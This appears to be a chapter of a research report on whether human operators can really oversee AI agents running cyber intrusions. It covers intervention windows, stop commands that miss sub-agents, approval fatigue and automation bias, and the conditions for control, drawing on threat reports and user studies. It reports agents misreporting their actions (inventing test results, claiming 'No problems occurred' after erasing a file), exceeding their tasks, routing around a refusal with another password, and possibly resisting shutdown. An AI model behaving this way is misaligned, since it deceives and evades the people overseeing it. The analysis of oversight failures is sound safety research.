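An operator on the loop can read every line of an agent's log and still prevent nothing, if the agent finishes before the operator acts. The time available is the *intervention window*, which runs from the first sign of a harmful action to the moment it can no longer be undone. To stop the harm, the operator has to do four things within that window:

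time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to halt < intervention window

Suppose the freight company has hired a tester whose contract forbids removing real customer records. The tester's agent starts copying 60 gigabytes of those records to an outside server, which takes 20 minutes. The times below are invented to show how easily a few delays add up.

| | Tester watching one agent | Tester watching ten |
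|---|---|---|
| Notice the copying | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Understand what it is | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Decide to stop it | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Halt the agent | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Total | 6 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Records already gone | 18 gigabytes | All 60 gigabytes |

The tester with one agent keeps 42 gigabytes inside the company, but the other 18 have already left. The tester can protect each record only until it leaves the network. If the agent copied the most sensitive records first, the tester has saved only the least sensitive ones.

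The tester could do better by halting the agent on suspicion and working out afterwards what it was doing. With one agent, that would take about two minutes and lose 6 gigabytes. This works well if a false alarm does little harm, as when the agent can resume where it stopped.

### What lengthens each step

An operator who checks a log every ten minutes will notice a new entry after five minutes on average, and after ten at worst. An alert is faster, but it covers only actions that somebody listed beforehand. Some sub-agents report only when they have finished a job, so the operator may first learn of a theft when the copying is complete and it is too late to stop it.

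An operator who hasn't followed the earlier steps takes longer to understand what the agent is doing. A log entry might show only that the agent is reading from "FR-DB-02", and the operator has to find out that this is the customer database. The agent's own explanation may be wrong, as Claude's sometimes were in the GTG-1002 campaign. Even specialists can need days to understand an operation. Anthropic spent ten days mapping GTG-1002 after detecting it, and banned accounts as it identified them. But Anthropic was reconstructing someone else's operation, while an operator at least knows what the agent was instructed to do.

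Deciding whether to stop takes longest when the operator has a lot to lose by stopping or needs someone else to agree. A tester who phones the client for advice could easily use up the 20 minutes. A criminal needs nobody's permission, but may see no reason to stop. Operators can make most of this decision in advance with a standing instruction, such as "halt if any customer record leaves the network", if the agent or a separate program can recognise when this happens.

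An agent has stopped only after its last action, which may come some time after the operator presses the stop button. It might finish the command it is running, or work through others it has already sent. An operator who has never tested the stop command doesn't know how long the agent will take to stop.

### Five minutes away from the screen

At its peak, GTG-1002's campaign ran at what Anthropic calls "multiple operations per second". The lowest whole number that fits this description is two. If an operator leaves the screen for five minutes at that rate, the agents take

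2 actions per second × 300 seconds = 600 actions

If the operator returns and spends five seconds reading about each action, reading the backlog takes 50 minutes, during which the agents take another 6,000 actions. The operator can read only a tenth of what the agents do, so the backlog grows as long as they keep running.

Counting actions exaggerates the danger, because most of them are harmless. The 600 actions might include 590 routine checks on whether a machine responds, nine failed logins and one successful login to a payroll system. The campaign was also spread over several targets, so any one organisation might have received only a few dozen of the 600. The operator has to find the payroll login among the other 599 actions before the agent uses its access to that system.

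A summary would help with this, but it lets the agent decide which actions need the operator's attention. A program that flags every login to a listed system would be more dependable.

### Which actions somebody can still undo

The length of the window depends heavily on the kind of action.

| Action | Does halting help while it is under way? | Can somebody undo it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a network | Yes, it prevents the rest of the scan | There is usually nothing to undo, unless the scan broke something |
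| Creating an account | Rarely, because it takes seconds | Yes, if somebody knows the account exists |
| Encrypting files | Yes, for files the agent hasn't reached | Only with the key or an intact backup |
| Copying data out | Yes, for data that hasn't left | No |
| Sending a ransom demand | No | No |

An operator who discovers the next morning that an agent created an account can still delete it, although this doesn't reverse anything the agent did with it overnight. If the agent copied data, the operator can delete that copy but can't prove to the victim that no others exist. An operator can withdraw a ransom demand by sending another message, but the victim may already have called the police or warned its customers.

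One action can also make another irreversible. Encryption does much less lasting damage if the victim has good backups, but ransomware groups now actively target backups and other systems that victims need for recovery, according to *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security company Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026). Anthropic reports that in one of GTG-50029's intrusions, the actor tampered with the victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back. An operator who halts an agent after it has ruined the backups but before it encrypts anything has saved the files, but the victim has lost its protection against the next attack.

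Undoing a change also requires a record of it. Kutscher reports that one type of backdoor stayed on victims' systems for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days. A victim that discovers the backdoor after those logs are deleted may have no way to tell what else the intruder changed.

Watching an agent is a reasonable way to control scanning, and often account creation. For theft and ransom demands, the agent needs to wait for the operator's approval, because objecting afterwards achieves little.

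### How fast current intrusions move

Most published figures on speed cover all intrusions, whether or not they used AI. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures *breakout time*, the time from an intruder's first access to their movement onto another system. It averaged 29 minutes among criminal intrusions in 2025, down from about 48 the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

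Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) puts the time from first access to data theft at 72 minutes in "the fastest cases". KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) defines these as the fastest 25% of intrusions and gives the previous year's figure as 285 minutes. Most intruders therefore took longer than 72 minutes.

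Kutscher reports that when one criminal group broke in and handed its access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software as part of the break-in, so there is hardly any gap in which to reconsider, and the 22 seconds shouldn't be read as time someone spent deciding. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

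Far fewer figures exist for intrusions run by AI agents. Anthropic reports breaches completed in two to three hours, including the ShinyHunters intrusion in which one stolen token led to full control of a cloud environment.

In another case Google investigated, from the second quarter of 2026, attackers broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass credential-harvesting campaign in under six hours, according to Mitchell's *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attackers, probably criminals after money, assembled the agent system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. CyberInsider reports that agents managed the scans and fixed errors without continuous human input, and that the campaign took thousands of credentials belonging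 to third parties.

The six hours include the planning and building, when the attacker was presumably at the keyboard. The published accounts don't give a separate time for the harvesting, which an operator would have had to interrupt. If the agents took 3,000 credentials in the final hour, or 50 a minute, they would have taken 300 while an operator spent six minutes stopping them. The phrase "without continuous human input" also leaves it unclear whether the attacker watched the agents or left them alone.

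| Measure | Time | Intrusions covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to another system | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | All criminal intrusions observed in 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| First access to data theft | 72 minutes | Fastest quarter of all major incidents investigated, October 2024 to September 2025 | KBI.Media |
| First access to hand-off | 22 seconds (median) | Intrusions investigated in 2025 that involved a hand-off | Kutscher |
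| Completing a breach | 2 to 3 hours | Selected AI-run cases | Anthropic |
| Planning, building and running a campaign | Under 6 hours | One AI-run case | CyberInsider |

These figures don't show that AI-run intrusions are faster than others. The AI-run breaches took longer than the fastest quarter of all intrusions, although the measurements may not start and end at the same points. Palo Alto Networks credits AI with shortening attacks, but Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Better comparisons may become possible because CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report, which had counted only hands-on intrusions, added automated ones in its August 2026 edition, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

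The figures show that an intrusion can spread from the first machine to the second while an operator is away for half an hour. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told SiliconANGLE that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". By "we" Hultquist meant defenders, but a criminal who chooses such an attack also loses most of the chance to correct it.

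### When nobody answers

Under management by exception, an agent proceeds unless the operator objects. Some operators might combine this with approval gates by adding a timer, so that the agent asks for approval but proceeds if nobody answers within, say, five minutes. Whenever the timer runs out, the operator is at best on the loop, even though the approval request makes it look as if a human is in the loop.

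Suppose 30 agents each make a request every half hour, or 60 an hour in total. An operator who spends six minutes on each request can answer 10 an hour. The agents go ahead with the other 50, and the log may record them all as approved. If six of the 60 requests should be refused, the operator will probably see only one of those six.

The agents treat silence as approval, so they approve everything while the operator is asleep. Silence can mean that the operator agreed, fell asleep, lost the internet connection or was reading another request, and the agents can't distinguish between these cases.

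An agent that halts by default does not take any action reserved for the operator without the operator's approval. The operator still answers only 10 requests an hour, so agents with unanswered requests have to wait. An authorised tester can usually accept the delay, but a criminal in a hurry has a reason to let agents proceed when a timer runs out.

An operator could let agents run freely but have them halt unless someone confirms every fifteen minutes that a person is present. This limits how long the agents can run unattended. At two actions a second, they could still take 1,800 actions between confirmations, so the operator would also need to require human approval before theft and other irreversible steps.

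Halting partway through an action isn't always safe. Suppose the tester's agent switches off the freight company's booking server for a test it expects to finish in two minutes. If the agent halts because the tester doesn't answer, the server stays off and the drivers can't collect their parcels. The agent should stop before it switches the server off, or carry instructions to switch it back on before stopping. If the agent halts by default, the tester should therefore decide before the test at which points it can do so safely.

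### What a stop command may not reach

A stop command may reach only the lead agent. Sub-agents that are already working can finish their tasks unless the system passes the command on to them. Scheduled jobs may also start again later, since the scheduler can run without the lead agent. GTG-20006 relied on such jobs, so ending a working session would not necessarily have stopped the theft.

Access can also outlast the agents that obtained it. Anthropic found that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials to get back in after a victim replaced the stolen ones. Stopping every agent would not have disabled those credentials. Once an operator hands access to someone else, as GTG-1002 appears to have done with other teams, only the recipients or the victim can stop that access from being used.

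Suppose a criminal attacking the freight company presses stop at two in the afternoon. The lead agent halts at once and the screen shows "stopped" from then on, but three sub-agents keep searching for up to ten minutes. At midnight, a scheduled job copies the day's new orders. The following week, someone who bought the dispatcher's password at noon on the day of the stop logs in.

To stop an operation completely, the operator needs a list of everything the agents started, created or passed on. Agents can keep such a list, and Claude documented GTG-1002's campaign in detail. But the operator has to trust that the list is complete, and can't use it to get back a password that has been sold. An authorised tester can at least give the list to the client, who can close accounts and change passwords that the tester's stop command can't affect.

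An AI company can also ban an operator's account, which stops agents that depend on it but doesn't remove access they have already gained. GTG-50020 and some ShinyHunters affiliates also ran agents on keys stolen from their victims, so banning their own accounts would not have stopped all their agents.

### Highly autonomous agents and the states that use them

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, have examined what could happen if states used agents that were much harder to stop. *When AI Runs the Operations*, their article in Just Security, summarises their 2026 report on *highly autonomous cyber-capable agents*, which could run entire campaigns by themselves at the level of sophisticated criminal groups and state hackers. The researchers expected that such agents might be feasible before the end of the decade.

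Some researchers argue that cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because people were in charge and could "pause, redirect, or abort" them. Agents would allow more frequent attacks on military systems, and states understand less well how agents fail. An agent might spread beyond its target, or another government might mistake its work for an attack on the systems that control nuclear weapons. In that case, an operator would have to intervene before the other government responds, which may be long before anyone has fixed the affected computers. The researchers consider this unlikely but potentially catastrophic.

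A state could lose control of an agent entirely if a design flaw caused the agent to drift from its purpose, an adversary subverted it, or several agents interacted in ways nobody anticipated. An agent built to survive an enemy's attempts to remove it would also be well equipped to resist its own operator. There would then be no upper limit on how long it could take to stop the agent, even if the operator noticed the problem quickly.

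For this reason, the researchers don't want states to rely only on technical fail-safes. They recommend that the United States require a written risk assessment and then approval from senior officials for high-risk operations. They also want states to promise not to use these agents against nuclear command systems. Both measures apply before launch, so they would still be useful if nobody could stop the agent afterwards.

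Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a follow-up by another researcher at the institute, applies the argument to a US programme that a presidential memorandum created in August 2026. Private companies under federal control will carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, and the memorandum does not rule out using agents. The follow-up calls for real-time monitoring, a narrow set of targets, and built-in ways for trained operators to intervene in an agent's work or shut the agent down. It cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as evidence that loss of control is already a real problem.

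That incident is good evidence that agents can leave a test environment and harm outsiders while pursuing a narrow task, but weaker evidence that they will resist being switched off. Neither article describes an agent defying a stop command in a real intrusion, so that claim is still a prediction.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to make them trustworthy, secure and governable. The researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute argue that technical weaknesses, lack of trust, poor governance and the risk of escalation reinforce one another. For example, if an officer can't tell why an agent chose a system, a faster stop button won't help much, because understanding the choice takes most of the time. Their conclusions are informed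 judgements, based on three months of expert discussions and a review of earlier work, and nobody has measured the gap.

### Slow espionage

Many spies have good reason to work slowly, because each action can alert the victim and a year of access to a ministry's network may be worth more than a large theft on the first day. Kutscher reports a median *dwell time* (how long an intruder goes undetected) of 122 days for espionage, compared with 14 days for all the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025.

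If an espionage agent reached twenty important decisions over 122 days, its operator would face about one every six days. That would leave time to read the evidence, consult a specialist and ask a superior whether a particular mailbox is worth the risk. The agent could halt at each decision and the operation would lose very little.

However, dwell time doesn't measure how fast an intruder acts. A spy could copy everything useful in the first hour and then do nothing for four months. Even in a slow operation, copying a mailbox may take only minutes, so an operator who only watches can still be too late to stop it. But the operator has time to put an approval gate before the copying and let the agent wait.

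Not all state operators take that advantage, as the pace of GTG-1002's espionage shows.

Secrecy can also make an agent harder to stop. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expect states to place small agents on victims' systems that make decisions locally and send out only the most valuable information. If such an agent contacted its operator once a week to avoid attention, a stop command could take up to seven days to arrive. The operator would have plenty of time to consider each report, but the agent would have to wait for an answer before acting for the operator to be sure of preventing an action.

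## Why approvals become automatic

*Rubber-stamping* means approving a request without the time, information or will to refuse it. An operator can have a whole day to consider a request and still approve it without reading it. Suppose the operator attacking the freight company has approved forty requests this week without trouble. The forty-first is for access to an archive server, and its sixth paragraph mentions that the server also runs the warehouse alarms. The operator types "yes" after three seconds, too soon to have read that far.

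Researchers have studied why approvals become automatic among ordinary computer users and among programmers whose agents were doing legitimate work, but not among intruders.

### Too many prompts

People respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call *habituation*. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since few people like to admit carelessness. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeated the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

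Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. This doesn't prove that users approve carelessly, because most requests may deserve approval. If 95 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 95 and stops the other five, while someone who never reads them approves all 100. *Waypoint* (2026) makes this point about an earlier coding tool, whose users approved 82% of the plans it produced.

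The same arithmetic helps explain why people stop reading. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds to read. If five requests in 100 are harmful, the reviewer reads for 10 minutes per harmful request. If a better agent makes only one harmful request in 1,000, the reviewer reads for more than eight hours per harmful request. Each harmful request may matter as much as before, but reading is a much worse use of the reviewer's time.

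People do save some attention for requests that look risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra rights, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. These cues may be less useful in an intrusion, where gaining rights and opening other people's files are routine. An operator who approves such requests all day has little reason to look more carefully at the next one.

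### Trusting an agent that is usually right

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. An experiment with programmers suggests that it can affect even people who look at what they are approving.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the automatic checks caught in another two, and contained an error that they missed in the remaining two. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

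Participants missed 43 of the 71 errors that the checks didn't reveal. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator's confidence in an agent's work is therefore poor evidence that the operator has examined it properly.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the error, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough to catch it.

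A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failed checks, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the second group included only six people, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone supervising an agent that gets hundreds of steps right between mistakes.

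Participants caught 27.8% of the hidden errors in the first half of the experiment and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. An intrusion operator seldom gets such clear feedback about which approvals were mistakes.

### Losing track, and losing the skill to judge

A person who intervenes needs *situation awareness*, an understanding of what is happening and what it means. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose it as they move from doing the work to watching it. If the freight-company operator had searched the network personally, they might remember that the dispatcher's computer also controls the warehouse doors. An operator who has read only the agent's reports has to work this out from them when a decision comes up, and the reports may not mention it.

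*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that programmers supervise agents by setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They can lose touch with the work in a different way under each method. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers sometimes treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. If the agent then departs from the plan, the person has approved actions it didn't take. Watching the agent also doesn't help much if the person looks away. One of twelve people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked.

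Over time, the person may also lose the skill needed to judge the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but must still handle the rare and difficult cases, which require the most skill.

Suppose an authorised tester has an agent handle every stolen password for two years. One day the agent proposes using an account that looks ordinary but runs the client's payroll. The tester would once have recognised the account's purpose from its name, but now approves the request because the agent's explanation sounds reasonable.

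Mitchell and colleagues add that someone who starts out with agents may never develop the skill. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates were in a similar position, as they often seem to have known little about the systems they were stealing from. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers caught 57.1% of the hidden errors, compared with 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 16.7% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners, but the results suggest that skill at the task helps more than experience with agents.

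One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as the work unfolds. The distinction is fair, but the improvement in the second half of the programming experiment suggests that people can learn to check better when they find out what they missed. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of automation and from people's own reports, so it makes Bainbridge's warning plausible for agents but doesn't show how quickly the skill fades.

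### Prompts that leave out the consequences

Some requests look harmless even to an alert and skilled reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into the report. When the agent asks to send the report, nothing in the request reveals the problem, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

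The researchers tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
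| Also the user's original rule and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the relevant steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to have helped considerably, although people took more than twice as long to use it. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, people whose prompt stated it approved unsafe requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower than people with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

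Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the harm depended on a link across several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two prompts. Many decisions in an intrusion depend on earlier steps in this way. For example, an operator could approve access to the freight company's backups and, days later, access to the key for them, without connecting the two.

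A clearer display can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues point out that one interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence.

Failures outside the laboratory follow a similar pattern. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of coding agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. A few involved both. In one case, approving what looked like a routine setup script meant approving whatever code it contained.

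These reports are good evidence of how review fails, but they can't show how often it fails, since people rarely post about an approval prompt that saved their files. The causes also overlap. The model contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and the software connecting it to the user's computer contributed to those in 218.

### Summaries written by the agent

A person supervising an agent usually learns what it did from the agent's own reports. These are a poor source on its mistakes, because they leave out any it didn't detect.

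Zhong and colleagues recorded how agents reacted to the damage in the reports where this was known. The agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of these reports, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by making up test results. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. So in about four-fifths of these cases, a user who relied on the agent's account would not have learned of the damage.

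*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) also found that users complained of agents misrepresenting their actions. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than did participants who only thought it could happen. These ratings may overstate how noticeable failures are, because participants could only report experiencing failures they had noticed.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could get worse. Developers sometimes train agents on users' reactions. If they count every approval as a success, an agent may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed reports that tired people approve. This prediction doesn't depend on anyone intending that result.

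A separate program could read the record and flag what the agent left out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether such monitors can find important choices that an agent didn't point out to the user. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for their prompts that uses recorded actions and ignores the agent's own account. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), and a reviewer who trusted it would have had no warning of the other 13.

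GTG-1002's operators had a similar problem on a larger scale. They reviewed findings for 2 to 10 minutes before approving exploitation, in a campaign where Claude made thousands of requests. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 480 words in two minutes and 2,400 in ten, which is enough for a summary but far too little for the log it summarizes.

If the log contained 3,000 requests and each took five seconds to read, the operator could read 120 of them (4%) in ten minutes, or 24 in two minutes. The operator would have to trust the summary for the rest.

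Claude's summaries in that campaign were sometimes wrong. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that simulates attacks to test AI systems, describes how Claude presented public information as an important discovery. People had to check whether credentials worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign.

The operators were weighing the time it takes to check an agent's claims against the risk of relying on false ones. In a hypothetical case, an agent reports 40 working passwords, and checking them at three minutes each would take two hours. If 15 of them don't work, an operator who skips the checks saves two hours but plans around access that doesn't exist. Failed logins might also alert the victim. A false discovery can do damage even after the intrusion ends, for instance if a state service passes a public document to its government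 as a secret.

The operators' checking is some evidence that they didn't approve everything automatically, at least when an error would hurt them. However, operators are likely to check less as models become more reliable.

### What people approve when an agent oversteps

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how people respond when an agent asks to do more than its task requires. In the study, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. For example, it asked to read their bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

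In one group, participants had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%. One of these actions was a phone call to confirm a flight, which few would consider alarming and 30 of the 34 participants approved. Excluding the call, they approved 66 of 204, or 32.4%. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read their private messages.

These participants spent about eight seconds on each action, and the whole study took around eleven minutes. Eighteen prompts are too few to cause the fatigue that programmers describe after hundreds. More likely, many of the extra actions looked helpful, so people approved them without asking whether they were part of the task.

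In a second group, a model handled some of the harmless actions and participants decided the rest. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. When the assistant later asked them about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time (133 of 199).

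Participants in that group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Those who had chosen "never" didn't see it, so the 66.8% leaves out many of the strictest answers and doesn't show that writing rules made people more lenient.

When the assistant asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 people who saw the request in the group with rules approved it (73.9%), compared with 12 of 34 (35.3%) in the group that reviewed every action. But another ten people in the group with rules had already chosen "never", and two had chosen "allow". If we count these as refusals and approvals, the assistant got to read the messages in 19 of 35 cases (54.3%), and the gap between the groups shrinks from about 39 percentage points to 19.

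The groups differed in other ways too. People with rules saw fewer requests, and Yan recruited 19 of the 35 after the random assignment had ended.

Comparing all overreaching actions, whether or not anyone saw a request, avoids the problem of the missing refusals. The group with rules let through 148 of 245 (60.4%), compared with 96 of 238 (40.3%) for the group that had to approve every action. Yan found a similar gap among randomly assigned participants. The rules as a whole seem to have protected less well, but the experiment can't identify which part of the design was responsible.

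Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. An operator's standing instructions could do the same. An instruction such as "Ask before opening a mailbox" protects a mailbox only if the operator sometimes says no.

### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer as a limited resource and concludes that more prompts can make an operation less safe if they tire the reviewer.

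Suppose an agent plans 100 actions, four of them harmful. If it requests approval for the 20 riskiest, which include three of the harmful ones, an alert reviewer who catches 80% of those stops 2.4 on average. If it requests approval for all 100, a tired reviewer who catches 30% of the harmful ones stops 1.2 on average. These numbers are invented, and a reviewer who stayed alert throughout would stop more harmful actions by reviewing all 100. An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

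Preventing risky actions from arising may help more than asking people to catch them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The strategy more reliably affected how often people faced a problematic action than whether they corrected one. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but didn't improve people's interventions as much. People also had to recognise when their judgement was needed, which a stop button alone can't ensure.

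Zhong and colleagues tried another approach, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them, so the agent can work without asking about each one. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This works well on the user's own computer, but an intruder can't hold back changes on a victim's server in the same way, and no file system can make an agent forget a secret it has read. An authorised tester could get some of the benefit from the isolated replicas that Ghanem recommends.

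In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. With experience, people seem to move from being in the loop to being on it. Agents also stop to ask more often as tasks become more complex, which may bring people back at useful moments.

Experienced users' more frequent interruptions are the best reason to doubt that automatic approval always means inattention. These users may have learned which actions are safe to ignore and when to step in. But someone who no longer answers prompts can object only by interrupting, so they would interrupt more even if their attention stayed the same. We also can't tell from the interruptions how many harmful actions users missed, or whether they stopped the others in time.

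### Whether intruders are more careful

An intruder has a strong reason to check an agent's work, because a mistake can expose the operation. A clumsy login may lose the intruder months of access, and a careless message may help the police identify them. Several people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked more when the stakes were high. By that standard, a criminal who risks prison should check more carefully than a programmer who can restore yesterday's files.

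On the other hand, much of the harm falls on people the intruder will never meet. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give one full control of a system. They were protecting their own or their employer's data and machines, whereas an intruder's agent requests access to someone else's, and the intruder wants it to succeed.

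Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an agent if they benefit when its output is approved, but a criminal operator nearly always does. Personal risk may not make people careful, since many users in the reports Zhong and colleagues examined had switched off the prompts that protected their own files.

Intruders may well be more careful about avoiding detection and less careful about disrupting other people's work. Suppose the agent in the freight company's network asks to restart a server at noon. The operator checks whether the restart will set off an alert, finds that it won't, and approves it. This is a proper review by the operator's standards, but the operator never asks whether drivers are using the server to find their next delivery, so the review does nothing to protect them.

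Authorised testers have more reason to think about the drivers, because the client will complain. But the testers Yu and colleagues studied were working within an agreed scope, and they still mostly told the agent to carry on when it asked or reported something.

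## How to tell whether anyone was in control

An operator can approve every step of an intrusion without affecting it. Suppose the agent in the freight company's network asks to "continue with FR-DB-02", and the operator says yes without knowing that this is the customer database. The agent would have copied the same records with nobody at the keyboard, so no human controlled the theft, even though the log contains a human approval.

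### Conditions for control

A person controls a decision if they know what is about to happen, have enough time to consider it, are competent to judge it, are free to refuse, and can make the agent stop. If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. For example, an operator who understands that a theft is about to happen can't prevent it if the stop button doesn't work.

Ghanem, whose framework covers AI that builds, defends and tests software, sets similar conditions for legitimate work. A reviewer must be able to do the task unaided and must see the evidence, where it came from and how uncertain the agent is. The reviewer must also have more time than a competent person would need to review the action, and someone must have tested the mechanism for stopping the agent. Ghanem writes that an operator who lacks the competence, information or time "is not oversight".

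Giving an operator a "no" button does not ensure that they are free to refuse. A junior officer in a state service can refuse a request, but a superior who has promised a minister the files by Friday will probably overrule them. An agent can also make a refusal meaningless if, when the operator won't let it use the dispatcher's password to reach a database, it gets in with another one.

Ghanem also wants reviewers to be independent of the team that runs the agents. This condition protects other people from the operation, and a criminal operator can't meet it. But a criminal who reads and understands every request and picks the most damaging option still has full control.

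Responsibility doesn't require control. People often answer for things they can't judge, such as a contract they signed without reading, and in Ghanem's framework a named person answers for an agent's actions even when it acts with nobody in the loop. Similarly, an operator who approves everything is just as much to blame for the attack, even though their approvals could not have prevented any of it. These cases therefore don't show that the conditions for control are too strict.

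### A log of 100 approvals

Suppose a tester working for the freight company approves all 100 requests that an agent makes in a week. The tester may never have read them, or the agent may have proposed nothing the tester should have refused.

| | All 100 requests are sound | 5 of the 100 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Tester catches every bad request | 100 approved | 95 approved |
| Tester reads nothing | 100 approved | 100 approved |

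A 100% approval rate rules out only one of these four situations. To distinguish the other three, the client needs more log data than the approvals. In the invented figures below, both testers approved all 100 requests, and the client separately planted five bad requests.

| Condition | Sign in the log | Careful tester | Careless tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Requests changed before approval | 14 | 0 |
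| Enough time | Median time per decision | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Competence | Planted errors refused | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Freedom to refuse | Share of the agent's own requests refused | 0% | 0% |
| A working stop | Interruptions | 6, and the agent stopped within 10 seconds each time | 0 |

A tester's changes to requests are good evidence of control because their content can show what the tester knew. A tester who replies "use the backup copy, because the live server prints the parcel labels" must have known something about the company. Changes also help explain a high approval rate, since the count may include only the approval when a tester sends back a bad request and then approves the corrected version.

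How long a tester takes to answer a request is more useful for ruling out control than for establishing it. Nobody can read a 400-word request in three seconds, but a tester who takes four minutes may have spent most of that time on something else.

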